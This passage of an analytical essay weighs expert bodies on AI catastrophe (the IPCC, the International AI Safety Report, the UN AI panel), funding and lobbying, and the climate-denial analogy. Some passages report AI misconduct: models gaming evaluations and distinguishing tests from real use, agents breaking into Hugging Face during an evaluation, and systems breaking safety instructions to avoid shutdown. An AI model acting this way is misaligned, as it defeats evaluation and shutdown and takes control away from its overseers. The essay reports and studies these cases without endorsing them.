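2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected leadership chooses among them. For the physical science volume of 2013, Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and 50 review editors from 39 countries, plus more than 600 contributing authors.
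3. The authors write drafts. Outside experts comment on the first, and experts and governments comment on the second. An older version of the rules, excerpted in National Academies' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, normally gave experts eight weeks.
4. Review editors, who don't write the chapters, check that the authors have considered the comments properly. The IPCC (2024) also expects them to make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies.
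5. Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until all of them accept the wording. They accept the chapters without such a discussion, which for the IPCC (2024) means agreeing that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

The IPCC uses fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale runs from very low to very high confidence, depending on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. These terms let outsiders see how the IPCC's judgment changes. It thought it likely in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely (at least 95%) in 2013.

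An AI panel that used these scales would probably assign low confidence to any estimate of the chance of extinction, because there is little evidence and specialists disagree. Readers could easily mistake low confidence in an estimate for a low probability of extinction.

Line-by-line approval gives politicians influence over a scientific summary. *Politics of Approval* describes this step as governments' last opportunity to contain or elevate the report's message. Yet approval also makes the summary more credible. A government that depends on oil has a strong reason to reject the finding that burning oil warms the planet, so its consent is better evidence than that of a government with nothing to lose. A finding's omission is much weaker evidence against the finding, since a few reluctant delegations may have blocked it.

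The IPCC has also passed Anderson's test of answering critics. After errors were found in its 2007 report, it asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, to review its procedures. The IPCC (2011) then revised its rules.

### Two panels on AI

The table compares the three bodies. The details for AI come from the latest safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the UN panel's founding resolution (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), and the panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

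| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess research on climate change | Assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Selection | Governments nominate authors and the elected leadership chooses | A chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
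| Review | Two rounds, overseen by review editors | Subject experts, then advisers, companies and civil-society groups | Wider consultation with outside experts follows the preliminary report |
| Final say | Authors on the chapters, governments on the summary | The writing team, with ultimate responsibility resting on the chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Latest main report | 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 (preliminary) |

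Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the safety report. The first edition, of January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For the second, Bengio and his team narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Readers therefore can't use the 2026 edition to compare loss of control with many of the harms Bender and Gebru want regulators to tackle first.

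Governments advise on the safety report but don't approve it, so they can't remove sentences they dislike and don't have to defend what it says. A press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as "backed by" a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. According to the report itself, however, the nominees provided "technical feedback only", and the text doesn't necessarily represent any government's view.

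The UN panel's members first met in March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. No member has to endorse every point, but governments shaped the mandate. In one June 2025 draft, the United Nations (2025) asked for "scientific assessments". In a later draft, the United Nations (2025) asked for "evidence-based" ones from a panel with "balanced geographic representation". The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

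The two AI bodies are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report, which the UN report cites repeatedly. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement between the two bodies adds less evidence than agreement between separate groups would. It still adds some evidence, since most of the UN panel's 40 members have no listed role in the safety report.

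### What they report about loss of control

The 2026 safety report discusses scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This could happen if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. According to the same summary, the report cautions that experts differ widely on how likely this is. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an unsigned digest from AI Governance Tracker, adds that current systems can't yet cause a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

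The 2025 edition had described the disagreement in more detail. Some experts thought loss of control in the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. This description covers both LeCun's view and Hinton's but leaves open whether either is right.

Bengio and colleagues treat the pace of progress in much the same way, considering it plausible that by 2030 progress could slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI starts to speed up AI research. The range honestly reflects their uncertainty, but almost any future would fit it, so it won't give the team the sort of track record that Goldman valued. The 2026 edition adds more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development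 and the Forecasting Research Institute, and readers will be able to check some of them.

Bengio and colleagues warned in their February assessment that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The break-in makes the warning about evaluations look well founded, though it was not the permanent loss of control that some experts fear.

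The UN panel hedges less about control. It states that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems don't exist yet. It also reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, but it gives no probability that people will lose control.

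The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, and it does this well on economics. It contrasts a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect, and it presents growth forecasts that differ enormously. But it doesn't describe how experts divide on loss of control. It also omits loss of control from its list of seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, which include jobs, the environment and biological weapons. The panel calls these only examples, but the omission is odd when the other report, under the same chair, found expert opinion so divided.

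An expert who dismisses warnings of AI catastrophe could still accept much of what the panel wrote. Ng, for example, thinks engineers will learn to control AI by fixing faults, and he could agree that they don't yet know how. Some of the panel's claims have weaker support. In one passage on the lack of reliable control methods, the panel cites a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper co-written by Nate Soares, the campaigner who spoke at Harvard. That paper can define the problem, but it is too old to show what methods existed in 2026.

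Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence that may arrive too late, but they also frame the choice facing governments a little differently. The safety report describes risks on both sides, since acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The UN panel emphasises the danger of waiting. Biddle and Leuschner's distinction between public and producer risks applies here, because a reader who sees only the danger of delay will find early action easier to justify.

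### Does an alarmed chair weaken the reports?

Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction and is ultimately responsible for the safety report. Staff of Mila, his institute in Montreal, share the secretariat with the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the published account of the process, the writers and the chair decide which reviewers' comments to accept, and there is no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors to check their decisions.

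The list of contributors is some reassurance. Hinton and Russell are senior advisers, but so are Dietterich, who thought the AI Impacts survey was slanted towards alarm, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims of imminent superintelligence. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. LeCun, Ng, Bender and Gebru aren't among the named writers, senior advisers or informal reviewers, although Meta, where LeCun used to work, reviewed a draft.

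The text is better evidence than the list. A chair who wanted to impose his own alarm would have had little reason to mention a possible plateau in AI progress or wide disagreement about loss of control. The report is more credible on those points because a reader wouldn't expect them from him. His position makes the passages that support alarm less credible, and they would carry more weight if LeCun had chaired the same report and left them in.

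The chair's influence is more visible in the publicity than in the text. Bengio said in the UN report's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This claim is true but weak, because even Ng couldn't offer such a guarantee.

Reuters built its story around the remark, which reached readers under headlines such as The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The headline isn't false, because the panel did warn that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But someone who reads only the headline could easily imagine machines taking over, whereas the panel's first example was novices using AI for fraud, cyberattacks and other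 malicious purposes.

Other outlets reported the same document differently. NDTV's headline, *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, gave both sides. In *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, dpa-AFX attributed the quoted words to the study, but Xinhua attributed them to the other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, seems to garble Bengio's sentence.

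The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* presented the report as a call for action, although the panel isn't supposed to prescribe policy. That reading had some basis, since the panel had written that AI agents are a change that "demands action". The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, went further. He told governments "do not wait" and declared, as UN News (2026) reports, that "the science is here", although the panel's central complaint was that much of the science is missing.

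### When a government withholds support

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. The following February, 117 countries, including China, Russia and America's European allies, voted to appoint its members, while the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said the country would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reports.

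Guterres in effect replied to the second point by saying that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The resolution also required an open call with published criteria, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. But it didn't require the UN to publish those disclosures, so outsiders may be unable to check them. The American objection has some force on that point, but it would apply equally to a panel that had dismissed the danger.

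The United States is also not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 safety report. Both the UN panel and the report still draw on American expertise. The panel has two American members, the most its rules allow for any nationality, and reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on the report.

A government's refusal to support a panel is poor evidence about whether the panel is right, since governments have diplomatic and commercial reasons for refusing. But a refusal may limit what the panel can find out. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. American companies are among the leading developers, so the US government could do more than any other to widen that access.

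If Levy is right that people take shared values as a sign of goodwill, some Americans who support their government will trust the UN panel less because the government refused to back it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that institutions without that balance "lose authority and wither". Support from 117 governments gives the panel some legitimacy, but it could lose credibility if it tried to please them all.

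### Do people believe what a panel reports?

To test directly whether the source matters, an experiment would show two groups the same sentence about loss of control, attributed to the UN panel for one group and to unnamed researchers for the other. The experiments by Imundo and Rapp, and those in Koehler's review, address this only indirectly, by showing that it helps to tell readers when experts broadly agree. An assessment body can report such agreement about global warming, but there is no broad agreement about AI catastrophe for it to report.

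Publishing an assessment doesn't ensure that the public hears about it. The IPCC had been issuing reports for 27 years when Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker reported that the public still greatly underestimated agreement among climate scientists. The underestimate might have been even larger without the IPCC, but its reports hadn't eliminated it.

The AI panels brought together a large group of specialists, advised by people from both camps, who judged loss of control worth a chapter section and reported that experts disagree about it. This is evidence against the podcast speaker's claim of a scientific consensus that the idea is "cuckoo", and equally against any claim of a consensus that catastrophe is coming. It doesn't help a reader choose between Hinton's estimate and Ng's, because experts can disagree whichever estimate is closer to the truth.

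Both sides can also misuse an open verdict. Dismissive experts can cite it to show that nobody has proved the danger, and alarmed experts can cite it to show that nobody has ruled the danger out. Both points would be accurate, but neither helps to establish how large the danger is. The IPCC moved from "likely" to "very likely" because researchers had gathered more evidence about a warming that was already under way. AI panels could become more confident in the same way about narrower questions, such as how often agents disobey an instruction to shut down, long before they could do so about extinction.

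## Funding records and accusations of vested interest

Each side in the dispute over AI catastrophe accuses the others of a financial, professional or ideological vested interest. Readers tend to trust a speaker with a known stake somewhat less, as the Adelaide experiments found, so even an unfair accusation can do damage. Outsiders can check these accusations at least partly against grant records, lobbying disclosures and election filings.

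### Donors who fund work on AI catastrophe

The best-documented accusation concerns Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity.

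In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing scheme for AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

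Politico also listed much larger grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million by 2021, and the RAND Corporation, another think tank, received $15.5 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million a few months before it organised the extinction statement.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said the focus on extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the few companies able to meet its conditions. The donors had links to two of those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that it received no shares for the OpenAI grant and that rules for the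 most advanced models would cost the richest companies most.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the Politico report for Fortune, wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised the programme on its website, including the placements in Congress, but a senator's visitors might not have known who paid the aide they met. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both denied selecting fellows for their beliefs about AI. But an August 2022 document had said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said candidates needn't hold any particular worldview.

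Grants can change what lawmakers hear without changing any specialist's opinion. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of a field's 100 specialists are alarmed and that one in ten of each group advises politicians. Lawmakers hear from 2 alarmed advisers and 8 others. If a donor pays for 10 of the remaining alarmed specialists to move to Washington as advisers, the alarmed advisers outnumber the rest by 12 to 8. All the advisers may be sincere, but 80% of the field is still unalarmed.

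The donors don't obviously depend on alarm about AI. Coefficient Giving and the couple's foundation have committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes from 2026 to 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), so they would have other uses for their money if AI turned out to be harmless. A research group that exists to study AI catastrophe would have much more to lose.

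Some of these groups now depend indirectly on the companies they scrutinise. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. AI companies also fund safety research directly. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a £27 million fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). Safety researchers may therefore have financial reasons both to keep the public worried and to criticise particular companies less.

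Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to reduce the conflict. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, which Forbes India's *Change agents* valued at about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any shares it receives from future investments in AI companies to a malaria charity, to keep its policy work "credibly independent" (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). These steps address the profit motive, but they can't remove an ideological stake, since donors who believe in the danger still want their grantees to persuade people.

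Grantees don't always publish what would suit their funders. The publication Transformer discloses in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but it has also published long complaints about how insular AI safety researchers are.

### Do warnings help AI companies?

Critics make two accusations against the companies. The first is that talk of catastrophe is marketing, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The second is that such talk is an attempt at regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to restrain. Albergotti (2025) notes in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* that critics have accused Anthropic of both, saying it uses safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation.

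AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, published a fuller version in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a meeting of cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. They decided to call for more research rather than fight the evidence on smoking directly. Other industries copied them, including social media companies accused of designing addictive products. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and flood the debate with possible future dangers, which makes the documented ones look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can manage the technology.

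His evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with harms such as discrimination. That March, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in building new language models, but none of the executives among them paused. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising American companies' voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the Act.

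The sequence is real, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening, because ordinary lobbying could also explain it. The failure to pause doesn't prove bad faith either. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and may make nobody safer, so an executive could sincerely want a general pause and still refuse to go first. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. He thinks the executives noticed that the story worked and used it, which they could have done while believing it.

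The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, argued against the theory in 2024. If the fear of extinction served big technology companies, he reasoned, their leaders should be spreading it. He reviewed their public statements and found that Musk was the only current head of such a company to call AI an existential risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was not at all worried about AGI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of a takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Lovely also cites an account of a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg, backed by LeCun and other Facebook researchers, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings.

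This is good evidence against the claim that the industry as a whole invented the danger. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have given the warnings. Lovely answers that their worries came before their products. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He became more cheerful as the company grew, whereas someone using the warnings as marketing should have made them stronger as there was more to sell.

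Altman's record is also consistent with self-interest. OpenAI needed donors and engineers who cared about safety before it had a product, and investors who weren't frightened once it had customers. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant shows that a reputation for taking the danger seriously did bring OpenAI money early on. Lovely relies partly on an anonymous AI company employee who had discussed the subject privately with most of the relevant people and usually found their concern genuine, but outsiders can't check this.

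Critics compare a company that plays down a danger to the tobacco industry, and they suspect a company that plays one up of Kayser-Bril's strategy. If they would call either statement manipulation, neither is much evidence of it. A company's spending to get the rules it wants is better evidence of its motives.

### Lobbying and elections

In the third quarter of 2026 Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, counted a higher total of $7.5 million because companies use different accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter,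 according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

These filings list the subjects of lobbying. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that they don't reveal whether a company supported or opposed a given clause, or whether it got its way. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, describing the lobbying as an effort both to deter regulation and to win government support for the industry.

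Election spending shows each side's aims more clearly. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The table takes the networks' aims from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the sums raised from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

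| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised by late September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

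Andreessen and Horowitz run an investment firm with billions of dollars in AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the two investors gave $116 million and the Brockmans $50 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to Republicans and not all of it related to AI. Other counts of AI spending are lower than the table's. For example, Stan cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million across 68 races.

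The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary. Leading the Future's better overall record means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. By the election figures, however, the network that wants stricter rules spent more, and half of what it raised came from the AI company Anthropic. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, since a gift that pays for other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

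Both sides have also faced complaints about disclosure. Politico's sources wanted congressional fellows to disclose who funded their salaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

The evidence for the capture theory is mixed. In 2023 Altman urged Congress to license AI companies, as a firm hoping to shut out competitors might do. But OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed California's main AI safety bill, and OpenAI's president now funds a campaign against strict rules. Anthropic fits the theory better because it still asks for regulation. But its lobbying against a ban on state AI laws annoyed the Trump administration. In June 2026 the government halted the launch of one of its models over cybersecurity concerns.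 The benefit to Anthropic of rules that protected it from competitors could still outweigh such setbacks.

### What dismissive experts and present-harm critics stand to gain

Companies have reasons to welcome experts who call the danger imaginary. The risk researcher Seth Baum has argued that scepticism about superintelligence could become a political tool for them. It is harder to connect their money to what a particular expert says.

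LeCun worked for years at Meta, which has announced $65 million in AI-related political spending on state contests. He has since left and still dismisses the risk of extinction, so his salary there probably doesn't explain his opinion. His company AMI Labs now gains if investors believe his claim that large language models are a dead end. But he could make that claim without calling the models harmless, and a rival could have profited just as much from calling them dangerous. Ng's businesses teach people to use AI and would suffer if the public turned against it.

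Critics can say much more about the funding of alarmed experts, partly because private foundations in the United States have to list their grants in public tax returns, while individuals don't have to publish their salaries or shareholdings. Anyone who judges by public records will therefore find more against people who live on grants than against people who live on company pay, even if their stakes are equal.

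Present-harm critics also depend on donors and compete for attention. The Electronic Privacy Information Center reported in *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025) that a coalition of foundations called Humanity AI planned to fund it. Gebru runs a research institute, and Bender has co-written a popular book against AI hype. If governments put catastrophe first, they give less priority to the problems on which both built their reputations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who dismissed catastrophic risk as "speculative science fiction" in the Politico report, had co-written the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights. He told Politico that Congress might legislate on AI only once, so he was competing with Open Philanthropy's grantees to influence what might be the only legislation.

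None of this shows that these critics are insincere, and they have much less money at stake than an AI company does. But a reader who discounts a safety researcher's views because the researcher lives on grants should discount a grant-funded privacy campaigner's views just as much.

### When a stake matters

A speaker's funding is relevant to how far to trust their word, but not to whether their argument is valid, which depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Hinton's warning that a machine might adopt dangerous subgoals would be just as good or bad if Nvidia had paid him to give it. A reader who can follthe argument can judge it without considering who funded the speaker.

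Arguments often contain a premise that readers have to take on trust. The paper on an intelligence explosion, for example, relied on Anthropic's figure for how much of the company's research AI now does. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that financial interest is a good reason to want an independent audit of the figure.

As Levy pointed out about medicine, readers learn little from knowing that a speaker has a stake when every side has one. The size of the stake and the direction of the bias it creates matter more. Anthropic's stake is worth far more than a professor's book royalties, but people disagree about which way it biases the company.

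### Statements that cost the speaker something

People usually find a statement more credible when it harms the person making it. The best-known example in this dispute is Hinton, who gave up a senior post at Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Someone who was only promoting the industry would not have needed to leave. But at 75, Hinton had fewer years of salary to lose than a younger colleague would have had.

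An employee who resigns before his shares vest gives up more than a chief executive who warns of catastrophe but keeps his shares. Suppose 10% of employees who sincerely fear a catastrophe would resign before vesting, but only 1% of those who don't. Such a resignation then multiplies the odds that the employee is sincere by ten. The chief executive's warning might hardly change the odds that he is sincere.

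Promises to give money away are harder to judge. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion when the company listed at a record $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would still keep about $4 billion each on average. The pledge also gives them a charitable reason to want a high share price, since their causes would receive more. It is evidence that they are generous, but not that they would welcome a law that halved the company's value.

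The same test applies to reassurances about AI. An investor in AI who called for strict rules would be speaking against his interest, as would the head of a safety charity who told donors that the danger had shrunk.

One objection is that money isn't the only reward. People who leave AI companies with a warning can get interviews, invitations to testify and jobs at non-profits supported by donors like Coefficient Giving. These rewards offset some of what they lose by resigning and, for someone with few shares, might outweigh it. The objection is less convincing in Hinton's case, because he had already won his field's highest honour and was famous within it. Experts who dismiss the warnings get publicity too, since broadcasters who book Hinton often want somebody to disagree with him.

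Even a statement against the speaker's own interests is mainly evidence that the speaker believes it. Suppose specialists who honestly think the question through conclude that the danger is serious 60% of the time when it is serious, and 40% of the time when it isn't. A reader certain that Hinton is sincere should then multiply the odds of serious danger by only 1.5, which would raise a 10% probability to about 14%.

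## The comparison with climate denial, made from both sides

People who make accusations about money often add a historical comparison, usually to the tobacco and oil companies that cast doubt on research they disliked. Both sides of the AI dispute make this comparison. Some critics describe alarmed experts in terms that would fit climate contrarians, and some alarmed experts call their opponents deniers.

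### Alarmed experts as contrarians

Critics making the full comparison would say that a few famous people, speaking outside their speciality and mostly outside refereed journals, contradict what their field believes. Published examples of anyone saying all of this outright are hard to find. Critics usually make one part of the case at a time.

The Logic (2023) focused on the famous names. It described that year's open letters as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade people that AI threatens humanity. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, told its reporter about an email from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic.) The organisers of the Oregon Petition also used an eminent name, Frederick Seitz, to attract signatures. But Seitz was a physicist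 with no standing in climate research, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology they were warning about.

The technology blog Disconnect comes closer to accusing Hinton of speaking outside his field. Its writer accepts that Hinton advanced AI but thinks his claims about risk could be a distraction, and connects them with the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see human traits in a program and so overestimate it. The effect is named after an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. A brilliant engineer could make the same mistake, but Hinton's argument about unintended subgoals doesn't require a machine to have human traits.

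Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objects that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development asked rhetorical questions and gave no evidence of an unprecedented danger. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors. The money is real, but people who fear for their jobs could distrust AI without it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly argues, from a different political direction, that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" by drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative future systems.

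The full comparison is awkward because climate contrarians wanted governments to leave an industry alone, while most experts alarmed about AI want governments to restrict one. Kayser-Bril starts from the tobacco companies and has to argue that AI executives do the reverse. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, makes the most explicit comparison with the climate debate. It likens alarmed AI experts to environmentalists who exaggerate, rather than to contrarians. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe.) The piece was written by two long-standing critics of what they call the environmental movement's "anti-technology apocalypticism." They admit they have no special knowledge of AI, but they say their experience with environmental claims has taught them to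 examine each step on the way to a supposed disaster, because new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones.

Bender thinks the press already treats AI's critics as the contrarians. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the article, journalists listen credulously to people in the industry and either ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box".

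### Sceptics as deniers

The reverse comparison is much easier to find. Seth Baum made a careful version of it in 2018. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, whose goal is understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other goal, such as avoiding regulation. Tobacco companies developed politicised scepticism in the 1950s, and other industries later used it against research on acid rain and global warming.

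Baum thought manufactured doubt could work even better for superintelligence. Many of the people who understand the technology best are also building it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also been the ones studying whether it causes cancer. The uncertainty would be hard to resolve, and some of the companies developing the technology also run the platforms where people get their news.

Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and he found little politicised scepticism at the time. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and much of the debate was civil and took place in peer-reviewed journals. He suspected that some academics were politicising scepticism to protect AI's reputation, which had suffered when earlier booms ended in disappointment. Another suspected case was the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom some observers had likened to climate sceptics. Leading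 the Future's spending on the 2026 midterms is the kind of campaign Baum was watching for, although a donor can oppose strict rules without doubting that AI is dangerous.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adapted the language used about climate change denial to define AI risk denial as any "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He warned that such denial could delay safeguards, as climate denial had delayed government action, and that delay might be more dangerous with AI. He said a sudden leap to superintelligence would be like the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week.

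The definition requires a consensus. Yampolskiy finds one "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. But he answers the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried by saying that it misrepresents them and would be irrelevant anyway, because 2 + 2 wouldn't be 5 even if every mathematician believed it. He therefore seems to give weight to agreement among specialists only when they are alarmed.

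He could defend himself by saying that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, a point he makes elsewhere in the paper by comparing them to a cement specialist asked where to put emergency exits. But he would then need evidence that AI safety researchers judge the danger more accurately, and many of them probably chose the work because they already thought AI was dangerous. The remark about mathematicians also undermines his definition, because if scientists can't establish a fact by voting, disagreeing with the majority isn't enough to make someone a denier.

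Yampolskiy calls it "pure denialism" to deny the risks of existing AI systems, but he accepts "skepticism" as a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent ones, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test such systems yet. By that standard, LeCun and Ng are sceptics about AI catastrophe rather than deniers.

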